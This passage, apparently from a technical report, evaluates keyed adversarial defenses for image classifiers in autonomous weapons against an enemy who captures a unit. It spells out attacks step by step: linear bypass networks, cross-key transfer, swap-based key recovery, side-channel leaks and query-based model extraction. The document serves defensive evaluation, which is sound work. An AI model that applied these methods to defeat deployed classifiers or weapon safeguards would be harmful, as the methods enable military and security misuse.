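| Undefended network | 60.65 | 90.41 | 81.91 | 86.06 |
| Adversarially trained network (8/255) | 30.61 | 85.29 | 54.97 | 79.42 |
| Adversarially trained network (L2) | 21.17 | 69.00 | 39.20 | 71.92 |
| Ten surrogates with backward approximation | not reported | not reported | 51.17 | 71.89 |
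| All 23 stand-in models together | not reported | not reported | 37.04 | 68.41 |
| Bypass network | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.32 | 61.23 |

Shuffling failed completely, but without the bypass attack an evaluator could still have reported 69% accuracy under the L2 norm and called the defense promising. The attack's strength also didn't depend on a particular optimizer. At 8/255, projected gradient descent, the several-class variant and Square Attack each reduced accuracy to 0%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 0.18%.

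LINAC held up better. A single convolutional layer with 7,168 weights was enough to bypass it, and the captured classifier then got 95.35% of clean pictures right, compared with 93.08% with its key. An enemy who wants to use the classifier rather than fool it therefore doesn't need the key either. Projected gradient descent also reduced the bypass classifier's accuracy to 0%, so the captured weights have no robustness of their own. But the real system still classified about a third of the attacked pictures correctly.

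The two systems evidently agree on clean images but don't have the same weak spots. Rusu and colleagues plotted the boundaries between classes around five test images. The real system's boundaries looked jagged, while the bypass classifier's were smoother and were sometimes closer to the image and sometimes farther away. High clean accuracy in step 4 therefore doesn't guarantee that the attack will carry over.

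The measured accuracy depended heavily on the choice of attack. Through the bypass network, AutoAttack alone left LINAC with 68.34% accuracy at 8/255, while projected gradient descent alone left it with 44.05%. AutoAttack stops working on an image once one of its attacks fools the model it is run on, and a change that only just fools the bypass network may well fail on the real classifier. AutoAttack is a common benchmark, so some published accuracy figures for transferred attacks are probably too high. In the worst case here, a designer who tested only with AutoAttack images transferred from an undefended network would have reported 92.77% accuracy for the classifier that the bypass attack reduced to 35.32%.

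The combined figure somewhat understates the defense's accuracy against an enemy who gets one try. Someone who paints a truck has to choose one alteration without being able to run the real system, and the most effective single attack in these tests left 44% of pictures correctly classified. Projected gradient descent reached that level both through the bypass network (44.05%) and on the public L2-trained network (44.06%), so the captured weights gave that method almost no advantage at 8/255. They helped more on the L2 norm, where accuracy was 66.93% through the bypass network and 74.19% on the public one.

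A buyer should still treat 35.32% as an upper limit on the defense's accuracy under attack, because it comes from the designers' own 2022 attack, which used one small bypass network. A larger network, or several trained separately, might lower the figure, as ten surrogates were much more effective than one. Pooling the bypass images with those from the 23 other models could also lower the figure but not raise it. Even 35.32% is about half of what the best adversarially trained networks score on CIFAR-10 at the same perturbation budget without relying on a secret key.

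Rusu and colleagues also varied LINAC's settings, but only against projected gradient descent prepared on the L2-trained network. A small network with three hidden layers instead of five had higher clean accuracy (95.21%) and did slightly better at 8/255 and clearly better on the L2 norm (80.40% against 74.19%). But the smaller network may be easier to bypass, so the maker has to rerun the bypass attack after every design change, even one that improves these scores.

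### Other keyed steps

Rusu and colleagues ran the bypass attack on one shuffling scheme and on LINAC. We can only infer how other designs would do, though the mathematics gives some guidance.

A linear layer can reproduce bit flipping by giving each inverted value a weight of −1 and adding a constant, which takes only 48 more numbers for a 4-by-4 block. The designers' search had already got past this version of the defense, and the bypass attack would presumably do so more easily.

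The encryption method is harder to bypass because its cipher scatters neighboring brightness values, which no linear layer can imitate. But half of the values in each block aren't encrypted, and a bypass network could learn to pass those through and replace the rest with neutral values. The classifier might work well enough on half its input for the attack to succeed. The method's published accuracies come from tests against attackers who didn't try this.

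The keyed transformers that MaungMaung and colleagues tuned for ImageNet use the same kind of shuffle. At the largest block size, 16 by 16, a block has 768 values, so the linear layer would need 589,824 weights, less than 1% of the number in the transformer. If an enemy copies all the tuned weights, a linear bypass is the obvious attack, and the published accuracies of around 80% shouldn't count as evidence that this attack would fail.

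The sign flipping that Taran and colleagues use is also linear, so a weapon maker who wants to use it would have to assume it fails once an enemy has copied the weights.

In *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026) recovered pictures from a chip's power consumption while it ran a neural network. To hinder this, they replaced each pixel value with another by a fixed public rule, then tested this defense against an attacker who retrains on the changed pictures. The retrained attacker largely defeated it, and the defense reduced the chip owner's accuracy more than the attacker's. They concluded that a robust version would need transformations that are randomized or depend on the input. Block shuffling keeps its rule secret but applies the same rule to every picture, and a linear layer learned it. LINAC's output depends on the whole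 picture in a complicated way, which may be why it lost less.

### A checklist for judging a claimed result

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defenses they studied, and that each defense needs its own attack. No list of tests is therefore enough to certify a keyed defense. But a claim that fails on any of these points isn't yet evidence that the defense protects against an enemy who has the weights.

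1. The testers gave the attacker every weight, including those of the first and last layers, and withheld only the key.
2. They trained at least one bypass network, reported its size and clean accuracy, and tried a larger one if the first attack left many pictures standing.
3. They ran an attack without gradients on the real system, with the correct key, and reported the result even if it was embarrassing.
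4. Accuracy falls to the level of guessing when the budget reaches half the pixel range.
5. The transfer attacks include some prepared on adversarially trained networks.
6. The headline figure counts a picture as correct only if it survives every attack, and all the attacks were run on the same trained classifier.
7. The comparison with adversarial training uses the same budget and an equally determined attacker on both sides.
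8. The code and a set of trained weights are public, with a test key that outsiders can use to score their own attacks. Rusu and colleagues published all of these for LINAC.

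## Testing whether an attack made under one key works under another

An enemy who captures a weapon and reads its key can run the whole classifier and prepare alterations that fool it almost every time. The owner can re-key the weapons still in service, but this helps only if the old alterations fail on the re-keyed units. A good score against an enemy without the key doesn't show that those alterations will fail, so an evaluator has to test this separately.

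Evaluators can run the test without a captured unit by training a surrogate with the same recipe under any key. Alterations made using the surrogate should work about as well as those made using a captured weapon whose key the enemy has read. Enemies can train such surrogates too, so the test also covers an enemy who has captured nothing but knows the design and has similar training pictures.

### A free key change that protects nothing

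Whether an attack made under one key works under another depends on the whole function from raw image to label. An owner can change the key and reorder the first layer's weights to match without changing that function.

In the four-pixel example, the unit has weights (3, −1, 1, −2), and the key puts the pixel values 200, 180, 40 and 60 in the order 180, 60, 200, 40. Suppose a new key puts them in the order 40, 200, 60, 180, and the owner reorders the weights to match. The old attack darkens the first two pixels by 8 and brightens the last two by 8.

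| | Old key | New key |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled pixels | 180, 60, 200, 40 | 40, 200, 60, 180 |
| Weights | 3, −1, 1, −2 | −2, 1, −1, 3 |
| Score | 600 | 600 |
| Score after the old attack | 544 | 544 |
| Score with the other unit's key | −380 | −380 |

This key change needs no training and doesn't reduce accuracy, but every old attack works exactly as before. It could mislead a buyer because, as the last row shows, each unit gives a wildly wrong score with the other's key. Checking that the network fails with wrong keys would therefore not reveal the problem.

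Training a new network from scratch under the new key may not help either. Suppose the network begins with a patch embedding $E$, and the key reorders the values $b$ inside each patch with the matrix $Q$. The table that acts on the raw pixels is then $E' = EQ$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ changes it to

$$E' \leftarrow \big(E - \eta\, g\,(Qb)^{\mathsf T}\big)Q = E' - \eta\, g\, b^{\mathsf T}Q^{\mathsf T}Q = E' - \eta\, g\, b^{\mathsf T}$$

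where $g$ is the gradient of the loss at the layer's output. Because $Q^{\mathsf T}Q$ is the identity, the key drops out, and the update is the one an unkeyed network would get. If the starting weights are independent random numbers from one distribution, reordering them makes no difference on average. Two networks with different keys are then no more different than two unkeyed networks from separate training runs.

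The argument is exact only when the shuffled blocks fit evenly into the patches and training starts from random weights. It doesn't cover overlapping convolutional filters, LINAC, or networks fine-tuned from public weights, so whether attacks transfer between keys has to be measured for those designs.

### Setting up the test

The evaluator trains several networks, each with its own key and random starting weights. The evaluator then attacks one of them, the source $s$, with full knowledge of its key, and runs the altered images through another, the target $t$. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which counts only images that both networks classify correctly before the attack:

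$$\mathrm{ASR}_{s\to t} = \frac{\#\{x : f_s(x)=f_t(x)=y,\; f_t(x+\delta_s)\neq y\}}{\#\{x : f_s(x)=f_t(x)=y\}}$$

Here $f_s$ and $f_t$ include their keyed steps, and $\delta_s$ is the alteration computed on the source.

A low success rate can have three causes other than a good key. The attack may have failed on the source network, so the evaluator should also report that network's accuracy under attack. The attack may be of a kind that rarely transfers. Or the rate may be low because the two networks were trained separately, which the evaluator can check by repeating the test on two networks that share a key but started from different random weights.

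*Adversarial Defense via Image Denoising with Chaotic Encryption* (2022) tests the effect of the key separately from the effect of random starting weights. Its defense encrypts images with a key made of a few whole numbers, such as (2, 16, 8, 4, 1, 1). The attacker's and defender's models always start from different random weights, whether or not they share a key. Accuracy under attack was much higher when the keys differed, so the key itself added protection in that design.

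### Polynomial keys

*Sitatapatra* includes the other useful control, pairs of networks without keys. The table gives the second network's accuracy on images that Shumailov and colleagues altered to fool the first. In the keyed pairs, the first network's key allowed activations up to about 0.28 and the second's up to about 10.9.

| Attack | ResNet18, no keys | ResNet18, different keys | Small CIFAR-10 network, no keys | Small CIFAR-10 network, different keys |
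|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient, budget 0.02 | 50.16 | 59.41 | 24.22 | 38.64 |
| DeepFool | 88.20 | 77.27 | 27.34 | 76.25 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 15.00 | 20.55 | 10.47 | 11.48 |
| Carlini and Wagner, high confidence | 10.39 | 15.70 | 4.69 | 4.77 |

The keys helped the small network a great deal against DeepFool and moderately against the one-step attack, but added only 0 to 6 points against the strong attacks. The keyed ResNet18 did worse than the unkeyed one under DeepFool, though the alterations to its inputs were about five times as large, which biases the comparison against it. The paper lists the same clean accuracies, to two decimals, for the networks with and without keys. The researchers probably copied them from one table to the other, so it is hard to tell how the keys affect clean accuracy.

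The alarm was supposed to catch attacks that transferred from one key to another, but it almost never went off for fine changes to the images. Under the 50-step gradient attack, the second ResNet18 misclassified about 39% of the images, with hardly any alarms.

Two similar keys gave almost no protection in one direction. Shumailov and colleagues attacked LeNet5 networks with the Carlini and Wagner method and found that images prepared under $2x^2+4x+5<6$ reduced the accuracy of a network keyed with $2x^2+3x+5<6$ about as much as that of the source network. Attacks in the reverse direction didn't have this effect, although the alarm still caught a fairly large share of the images. An owner who re-keys therefore has to test attacks made under each compromised key against the new one, because testing only from new to old could miss the failure.

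### Block scrambling on two kinds of network

The group that developed block scrambling measured transfer on two architectures in 2022 and got opposite results. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples between Encrypted Models* used ResNet18, and *On the Adversarial Transferability of ConvMixer Models* used ConvMixer, which begins with a patch embedding. Both used CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, for APGD-CE, the strongest of the four AutoAttack methods in these tests. The keyed source network was trained on images shuffled in 4-by-4 blocks for ResNet18 and 16-by-16 blocks for ConvMixer.

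| Target's keyed step | ResNet18, undefended source | ResNet18, source with another key | ConvMixer, undefended source | ConvMixer, source with another key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling, 4 × 4 | 99.29 | 25.84 | 74.95 | 95.85 |
| Shuffling, 16 × 16 | 56.04 | 6.58 | 71.13 | 94.61 |
| Bit flipping, 4 × 4 | 99.22 | 8.37 | 72.57 | 95.13 |
| Bit flipping, 16 × 16 | 88.08 | 4.17 | 73.07 | 95.76 |
| Encryption, 4 × 4 | 81.81 | 4.44 | 30.74 | 45.84 |
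| Encryption, 16 × 16 | 24.37 | 3.68 | 30.59 | 45.42 |

Attacks made on one ResNet18 network with 4-by-4 shuffling always succeeded against another that used the same key, but about three quarters failed when the keys differed.

An enemy can also attack without using the captured network. Alterations made on an ordinary ResNet18 with no key fooled the shuffled network 99.29% of the time, and no choice of new key would have prevented that. The experiment may exaggerate this weakness because the researchers enlarged the 32-by-32 pictures to 224 by 224. Each pixel became roughly a 7-by-7 square, so many 4-by-4 blocks contained almost uniform color, and shuffling such a block does little except mix red, green and blue. When Rusu and colleagues shuffled CIFAR-10 pictures at their original size, the defended network still had 60.65% accuracy against alterations made on an undefended one.

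On ConvMixer, attacks made on a keyed network fooled networks with other keys about 95% of the time for shuffling and flipping, compared with 71% to 75% for attacks made on an undefended network. Re-keying a ConvMixer would thus have left it almost as exposed as before. The calculation above suggests the same for networks with patch embeddings, but the exact argument may not apply because the paper doesn't give the patch size. Encryption halved the success rate, but a key change does little to stop an enemy whose old attack still fools half the units' decisions.

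Success also depended heavily on the choice of attack. When transferred between ConvMixer networks with different 16-by-16 shuffles, APGD-CE succeeded on 94.61% of images, Square Attack on 16.05%, and FAB, which looks for the smallest change that works, on 1.82%. Testing with FAB alone would therefore have made re-keying look effective.

### LINAC under other keys

Rusu and colleagues trained ten complete LINAC classifiers as surrogates, using the ten keys that had worked best among their 100,000 guesses. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, attacks prepared on any one surrogate reduced the real classifier's accuracy to about 82%, and attacks prepared on all ten together reduced it to 75.64%. At an L2 budget of 0.5, accuracy fell to about 86.5% with one surrogate and 83.48% with all ten.

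A surrogate with the right design but the wrong key was therefore no better a source of attacks than an ordinary undefended network, which left 81.91% and 86.06%. Plots of the class boundaries around five test images also looked different under different keys. These results are the best published evidence that a key can make networks differ in ways that affect whether attacks transfer.

The evidence that attacks transfer poorly between LINAC keys is weaker than it looks, because gradient attacks worked poorly on the surrogates. At a perturbation size of 8/255, projected gradient descent from a single surrogate left about 88% accuracy and Square Attack about 83%, although the gradient method normally does better. Part of the apparent protection may arise because any LINAC network is hard to attack, rather than because the keys differ. Attacking each surrogate through its own bypass network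 would help separate these explanations, but Rusu and colleagues don't report such a test.

The surrogates also weren't the enemy's best source of attacks. Combined attacks from all 23 stand-in models left 37.04% accuracy at 8/255 and 68.41% on the L2 norm, while the bypass attack left 35.32% and 61.23%. The bypass attack needs the captured weights, but the stand-in attacks used neither the weights nor the defender's key, so they would work equally well after a key change. On these figures, re-keying after a theft of the weights alone recovers about 2 points of accuracy at 8/255 and 7 on the L2 norm, or somewhat more if the enemy combines all the attacks on the captured unit. Re-keying should recover more if the enemy has also read the key, but the re-keyed units would still have at most 37.04% accuracy at 8/255.

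### Guessed keys on ImageNet

Attacks prepared with a guessed key lowered the accuracy of MaungMaung and colleagues' 2023 patch-embedding defense by little more than a point, and by only half a point under the L2 norm. This is surprising given the 95% success rate of attacks between keyed ConvMixers, because both experiments used that architecture. The difference may arise because the 2023 design keeps most of the public network frozen and was tested with a smaller attack budget. The test also used the full AutoAttack suite, which tends to transfer poorly. Rerunning the test with APGD-CE alone would take little compute and help check the result.

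In the same table, a ResNet50 with the older 4-by-4 shuffling had a clean accuracy of 75.69%, and 66.95% against attacks prepared on an ordinary network. For attacks with a guessed key, the table lists 10.06%. Taken at face value, this means an attack made under one key destroyed most of the accuracy of a network with another, so re-keying that design on ImageNet would have been nearly useless.

The 10.06% needs confirmation because it may come from a different attack than the column heading suggests. The table's only note is that the testers evaluated the older network under its own stated threat model. In their follow-up paper, MaungMaung and colleagues kept the 66.95% but left the cell for the 10.06% blank. A maker considering this design should rerun the test before relying on either number.

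In the follow-up's own tests, the LoRA-tuned transformers that collapsed under guessed-key attacks at the pixel budget did just as badly under the L2 norm, with accuracies of 53.26%, 7.63% and 0.72% for the three block sizes. Producing a new keyed network also takes fewer processor-hours with LoRA, so a maker in a hurry to re-key would be tempted to use it.

### One alteration for every key

An enemy need not attack one key at a time. The method is public, so the enemy can train $n$ surrogates, each with its own key $K_i$ and weights $\theta_i$, and look for a single alteration that fools most of them:

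$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_{\theta_i}(t(x+\delta,K_i)),\,y\big)$$

This is a key-agnostic attack. It resembles averaging over random draws, except that each key here has a network trained to work with it.

For example, suppose the enemy trains two four-pixel units under different keys. After accounting for each scramble, the enemy finds that unit A multiplies the raw pixels by (2, 1, −3, 1) and unit B by (1, 2, 1, −3). The target, which the enemy has never seen, multiplies them by (1, 3, −2, −1). All three learned from similar pictures, so in each one, bright first and second pixels suggest a truck.

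| Attack prepared on | Change to the four pixels | Fall in the target's score |
|---|---|---|
| Unit A | −8, −8, +8, −8 | 40 |
| Unit B | −8, −8, −8, +8 | 24 |
| Average of both | −8, −8, +8, +8 | 56 |

Averaging across units cancels their individual differences and keeps what they share, which in this case gives the best possible attack on the target. The attack would fail if the keys made the networks rely on unrelated features. Designers want the keys to do this, but the networks can differ only so much because they all have to recognize the same trucks.

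When MaungMaung and colleagues averaged over their own imitation layers, the success rate was still rising at five pairs, the most they tried, but on the L2 norm it rose only from 7.13% with one pair to 8.41% with five. Each extra pair takes one pass through the ImageNet training images, so an enemy could easily train fifty. Fully tuning fifty transformers would take about 3,000 processor-hours, or eight days on 16 processors.

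The LINAC result with ten surrogates is a different kind of evidence, because the test tries ten separate alterations instead of optimizing one against all ten networks. The result overstates what a single alteration could do by allowing ten tries, but also understates it by omitting joint optimization. AprilPyone and Kiya's test, which averaged gradients from 30 guessed keys, is even weaker evidence about this attack. They ran all 30 keys through one captured network, which worked properly with none of them, instead of training a network for each key.

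When one of four keys leaked, the accuracy of Iijima and colleagues' keyed transformers fell by less than 3 points, so alterations made to fool one network evidently had little effect on the other three. This is somewhat encouraging for the defender, but the attack used a single known key and wasn't designed to work under unknown ones.

Nobody appears to have published a stronger cross-key test of these classifiers in 2025 or 2026. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) assumes a similar attacker, but for a detector rather than a re-keyed classifier. A maker can run such a test by training surrogates under many keys, adding public adversarially trained networks to the pool, and enlarging the pool until accuracy on a network with an unused key stops falling.

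## Keeping the key from being recovered after capture

An enemy who captures a weapon can try to read the key from its electronics, which takes a laboratory, or recover it from traces in the trained weights, which takes only computers and labeled pictures. AprilPyone and Kiya claim that nobody can extract their key from the training data or the model, but their own tests cast doubt on this for one of their three transformations.

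### Checking guesses against the weights

Anyone who has the weights can test guessed keys on labeled pictures, as the key counts above assumed. Nobody can limit the number of guesses, as a bank does with PINs, because the attacker has a copy of the file. Designers can't remove this weakness, because if the classifier worked just as well with wrong keys, the secret key would give it no protection.

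The enemy needs few pictures to check a guessed key. The LINAC classifier that Rusu and colleagues built gets 93% of pictures right with its key, and the best of their 100,000 wrong keys got 57%. Even if all 1.8 × 10¹⁹ wrong keys were as good as that one, the chance that any of them would get at least 180 out of 200 pictures right would be below 1 in 1,000, while the right key would do so about 19 times out of 20. The enemy can also drop most bad guesses early. A key that gets 30% of pictures right makes its third mistake after about four pictures on average, and the right key almost never makes three mistakes that soon.

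The table shows how long it would take to try every key at a thousand guesses a second, the rate used earlier, and with a million machines each working at that rate. On average, an attacker would find the right key halfway through.

| Keyed step | Possible keys | One machine | A million machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling, 2 × 2 blocks | 12!, or 4.8 × 10⁸ | 5.5 days | half a second |
| Flipping or encryption, 4 × 4 blocks | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 1,000 years | 9 hours |
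| Any step with a 64-bit key | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 million years | 585 years |
| Shuffling, 4 × 4 blocks | 48!, or 1.2 × 10⁶¹ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ years | 4 × 10⁴⁴ years |

A thousand guesses a second is a high estimate for an enemy attacking LINAC, because every guess requires fitting a new small network to each test picture. But 585 years is an uncomfortably small margin against a government that can build special hardware. A 128-bit key would remove that concern and add only eight bytes.

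How the maker generates the key matters as much as its length. Rusu and colleagues generated their 64-bit key with a standard random number program, using 42 as the starting number, and published both the key and the starting number. This is good practice in an experiment because it lets others repeat the work. If a weapon maker generated a key the same way from a secret 32-bit starting number, the enemy would have to try only 4.3 billion starting numbers, which would take one machine 50 days.

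### When a nearly right key is good enough

These search times apply only if the enemy needs the exact key. An enemy who only wants to fool the classifier may succeed with a key that gets most of the scramble right.

In the four-pixel example, the secret order is (2, 0, 3, 1), and the unit in effect multiplies the original pixels by 1, 3, −2 and −1. Suppose the enemy guesses (2, 0, 1, 3), which swaps the last two pixels. The weights then seem to be 1, 3, −1 and −2, and the truck's score seems to be 580 instead of 600. The best attack under this guess is to darken the first two pixels and brighten the last two. This is also the best attack on the real unit, and it lowers the score by the full 56. Two other wrong orders lead to the same attack, so 4 of the 24 orders, including the correct one, work equally well for the enemy. The search is therefore about a quarter as long as it would be if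 only the correct order worked.

The gap can be far wider with larger blocks. For 4-by-4 bit flipping, about one pattern in 1,600 agrees with the secret pattern on at least 36 of the 48 values. A machine that tries a thousand patterns a second would find one in a couple of seconds, but could take up to a thousand years to find the exact pattern. AprilPyone and Kiya don't report how the attack's success depends on the number of correct values, so it is unknown whether 36 would be enough. A maker should measure this before quoting a key length to a buyer.

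#### Three ways to estimate a key

AprilPyone and Kiya tested three search methods on CIFAR-10 classifiers with 4-by-4 blocks. In the simplest, the attacker tries up to 20,000 random keys on a single picture and keeps the first one that gives the right answer. This is a weak test because a network guessing at random among ten classes is right one time in ten, so the search probably stopped after a handful of keys. In another method, the attacker judges each random key by the classifier's average accuracy over a batch of pictures.

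In the third method, the attacker starts with a random key and swaps two entries of the shuffle order or flipping pattern at a time, keeping each swap that raises accuracy on 128 pictures. Going through all the pairs ten times takes 11,280 trial swaps and about 1.4 million classifications, which one graphics processor could probably do in minutes.

The table gives the percentage of pictures on which a projected gradient attack at 8/255 fooled the classifier when the attacker used the estimated key.

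| How the attacker got the key | Shuffling | Flipping | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random keys, checked on one picture | 3.80 | 3.50 | 1.70 |
| Random keys, checked on a batch | 4.45 | 3.82 | 1.23 |
| Swapping entries | 3.70 | 77.76 | 3.27 |

Random search was about as ineffective as attacking with an arbitrary wrong key. Swapping entries in the key broke the bit-flipping defense, even though trying all 3.2 × 10¹³ possible patterns would have taken one machine centuries.

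A random flipping pattern already has about half of its entries right, and each good swap corrects two more regardless of the others, so accuracy probably rises step by step toward the right pattern. A random shuffle puts only about one value in 48 in the right place. Correcting one or two more barely changes the network's input, so accuracy gives the search no guidance.

This doesn't explain why encryption held up, since encryption marks half the values in the same way as flipping. It may have held up because the cipher's password is part of the real secret. The key count leaves the password out, but a wrong password turns the marked values into the wrong numbers even where the pattern is correct. Or the search may have found a good pattern, and the attack may have failed because the cipher gives no useful gradients. Repeating the test with the correct password would help show which explanation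 is right.

AprilPyone and Kiya also point out that each key belongs to one model, so an attacker who estimates it can't use it against other models. That protects a company with a single server, but hundreds of drones may carry the same model and key, so a key recovered from one could be used against the rest.

#### LINAC's near misses

Rusu and colleagues scored each of their 100,000 guessed keys on only 100 pictures, so the scores are noisy and the highest ones exaggerate how well those keys work. But if every wrong key were 30% accurate, the best of 100,000 should have scored about 50% by chance, whereas the top ten actually scored between 54% and 57%. Some wrong keys therefore seem to work better than others. Even the average of 30% is three times the accuracy of random guessing, so a wrong key leaves much of the picture readable.

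An attacker probably couldn't find a LINAC key by improving a good guess step by step, as in the attack on bit flipping. The key is the seed of a random number generator, and changing one digit gives the small network completely different starting weights. An attacker could instead look for the starting weights directly, since anyone who has those and the pixel order can run the keyed step. By the published dimensions, there are about 269,000 starting weights. That is too many to guess, but training might find a set that is close enough, and an evaluator should try it. The bypass attack on LINAC was much cruder, because it used a single layer that worked the same way on every picture.

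### Traces of the key in a trained network

Kupek, Pasquini and Böhme (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Hiding Keys in Neural Networks*, studied how well a trained network hides its key, which they noted designers of keyed defenses often don't discuss. With full access to the networks, they tested a published keyed design and their own extensions of it on several models and datasets, and concluded that an attacker could extract key bits "with relatively limited effort". Their abstract gives no figures for the number of bits or the computing time.

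The design was probably the activation alarm that Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2018. It is the only keyed defense on the reading list in *Exploring the difficulty of hiding keys in neural networks*, the University of Innsbruck's outline of a master's project that Pasquini supervised on the same question.

If so, the result isn't surprising, because the key in that design is a set of activation limits. A network trained to keep its activations below 0.28 will mostly keep them below 0.28 when the enemy runs it, which reveals the limit. Shumailov and colleagues expected attackers to probe for the key and proposed changing it, for example by combining several functions that watch different ranges of activations. A new key helps the units that receive it, but training with that key also leaves traces, which the enemy can look for in the next unit it captures.

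Block shuffling leaves a different kind of trace, because the weights of the first layer fit one order of the pixels. The bypass attack exploits this fit without explicitly recovering the order. An enemy who worked out the whole order would still not know the seed that produced it, provided the maker used a cryptographic random number generator. But the order is enough to fool this classifier, so keeping the seed secret matters only if the maker also used it for something else, such as generating other units' keys.

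Building a proper cipher into the network may not hide the key. Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deep Neural Cryptography* that the two fit together badly, because ciphers turn bits into other bits using logic gates, while neural networks pass real numbers through linear layers and simple non-linear functions. An enemy with a copy of such a network could feed the cipher numbers that are neither 0 nor 1, which the cipher's designers never had to consider. The key would also be among the weights that the enemy has copied.

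### Where a weapon keeps its key

AprilPyone and Kiya describe two ways of handling the key. In an online image service, the user can send the key with each picture, so the service doesn't have to store it. In a self-driving car, the key has to stay with the system. A weapon that finds targets on its own also has to store the key, because it may have no radio link when it needs the key.

A military could still use part of the first arrangement by loading the key shortly before launch. An enemy who overran a depot would then get the weights but not the key, though a launched weapon would carry both.

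#### Protected chips

A secure element is a small chip that stores keys and uses them on request without releasing them. It suits jobs that run entirely inside the chip, such as signing a message. It suits a keyed classifier less well, because the rest of the classifier needs the result of the keyed step. If the chip passes the scrambled picture to an ordinary processor, the enemy can read it there and work out the shuffle. With LINAC, the transformed pictures wouldn't directly reveal the key, but the enemy could use them to train an imitation of the keyed step.

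The protected area therefore has to include the classifier's first layers and preferably the whole network. Protecting the whole network is demanding for a small chip, since the vision transformers described earlier have more than 86 million weights.

An ordinary cipher can protect the weights while the weapon is switched off. SCCH's *Hardware-Dependent Encryption for AI Models* (2024) outlines a scheme for factory machines that encrypts the model with a key derived from the machine's hardware, so a copied file won't run on a cloned machine. On a weapon, this would stop an enemy who could only read the storage, but not one who could switch on the original unit, because the unit must decrypt the weights to use them.

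A keyed defense is most useful when the weights leak by some route other than captured hardware, such as a maintenance computer or a theft from the manufacturer, or when the key is better protected than the weights. The key adds little if encryption keeps the enemy from reading the weights, because the enemy then can't mount attacks that require a copy of them. An enemy who defeats the hardware protection will probably get both the weights and the key.

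#### Leaks during operation

The usual security assurances for a modern cipher assume that an attacker sees only its inputs and outputs. Someone who holds the device can also measure side channels while it runs, such as its power use or timing, which may depend on the secret key.

Neural network hardware leaks in this way too. Etim and colleagues put their own circuit on the same programmable chip as the network and measured small voltage changes to recover pictures from the chip's power consumption. They needed no physical access to the chip.

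Etim and colleagues spell out the limits of their experiment. The network had a single layer and ran on its own under favorable conditions, and image-generating models filled in some of the color and detail. The team recovered the network's inputs but didn't look for keys. Cloud companies also don't yet let two customers share one such chip.

Still, they attacked the first layer, whose input in a keyed classifier is the scrambled picture that has to stay hidden. An enemy with the circuit board on a bench could take better measurements than a program running elsewhere on the chip.

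Trusted execution sets aside part of a processor and keeps other programs, including the operating system, from reading what happens there. That part could hold both the key and the classifier. Chip makers developed trusted execution mainly against malicious software, and many of them wholly or partly exclude attackers who physically hold the machine from their security claims. The separation may also be weaker than it looks. Etim and colleagues cite earlier work in which side-channel attacks crossed between supposedly isolated parts of a programmable chip.

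Tests of these keyed classifiers measured accuracy, so they don't show whether a particular chip would protect the key from a laboratory. To find out, a buyer would need specialists to attack the actual hardware with the time and equipment a hostile government would have.

### Erasing the key

A chip can overwrite a 64-bit key almost instantly, even when its battery is nearly empty. Protected chips can do this automatically when their sensors detect that someone has opened the case or that the voltage or temperature is outside its normal range.

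Sensors need power, and a weapon may sit in storage for years. A maker can fit a long-lasting battery or keep the key in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. The second option requires loading the key before each use, which suits a weapon whose key is loaded just before launch. A weapon that crashes or fails to explode is a harder case, because its electronics may keep running. The maker could have the chip erase the key after an impact, or once the longest possible flight time has passed.

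The chip has to erase the working copies of the key and any backups along with the key itself, because the working copies are just as useful to the enemy. Block shuffling keeps a list of 48 positions in memory, and the encryption method keeps a table of 256 encrypted brightness values. LINAC needs its 269,000 starting weights, about a megabyte, for every picture. The 2023 design that tunes a secret first and last layer has about 880,000 secret numbers.

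False alarms are also a problem because a classifier can keep running without its key. LINAC still gives answers with a wrong key, but most of them are wrong. If a hard landing or a cold night set off a false alarm that erased the key, the weapon could keep choosing targets with a broken classifier. The maker therefore has to make sure the weapon stops classifying as soon as the key is gone.

### A working unit needs no key

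An enemy with a working unit can use its outputs to improve an attack without recovering the key, as Square Attack did against the keyed transformer. Secret keys can therefore protect only units whose keys differ from the captured unit's.

How much the enemy learns from each query depends on what the unit reveals. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) lists five levels of output, from the most likely class alone to the raw scores for every class. A sealed weapon might show only which object it steers toward, the least informative level, while one with a maintenance port might show all the scores.

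With enough queries, the enemy may be able to copy the network itself. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) compares this with attacks on ciphers. Cryptographers design a cipher so that nobody can work out its key, even after choosing many inputs and seeing the results. Designers of neural networks mainly want accuracy and don't try to meet that standard. Most early extraction attacks needed the raw scores, but the 2024 paper presents one that needs only the class labels. The number of queries and the computing time grow polynomially with the size of the network, far more slowly than in a search through every possible key.

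An enemy who copies a network this way doesn't need to separate the key from the weights. A copy of a block-shuffled classifier would be an ordinary network that behaves like the keyed one, and the enemy could compute gradients on it directly. LINAC would be harder to copy because it fits a new small network to each picture rather than using a fixed set of layers.

The early demonstrations used networks much smaller than a weapon's classifier would be, but the methods are improving. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) deals with convolutional networks whose architecture the attacker doesn't know. AlphaGalileo's *Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI* announces a research group's countermeasure, which is aimed at a principle behind all the attacks the group studied. Independent researchers would need to test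 it before a weapon maker could depend on it.

A maker can also limit how many decisions a unit will make. Rusu and colleagues allowed Square Attack 10,000 tries per picture in each of ten restarts, and those 100,000 tries would take 56 minutes on a unit that processes 30 pictures a second. A missile that flies for ten minutes needs only 18,000 decisions, plus some for testing. If its protected chip counted decisions and erased the key after, say, 25,000, the enemy could finish only a quarter of that attack on a single picture. The limit would protect a drone that flies every day much less, and it would do nothing against an enemy who can reset the counter.

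## What can be proved about keyed robustness

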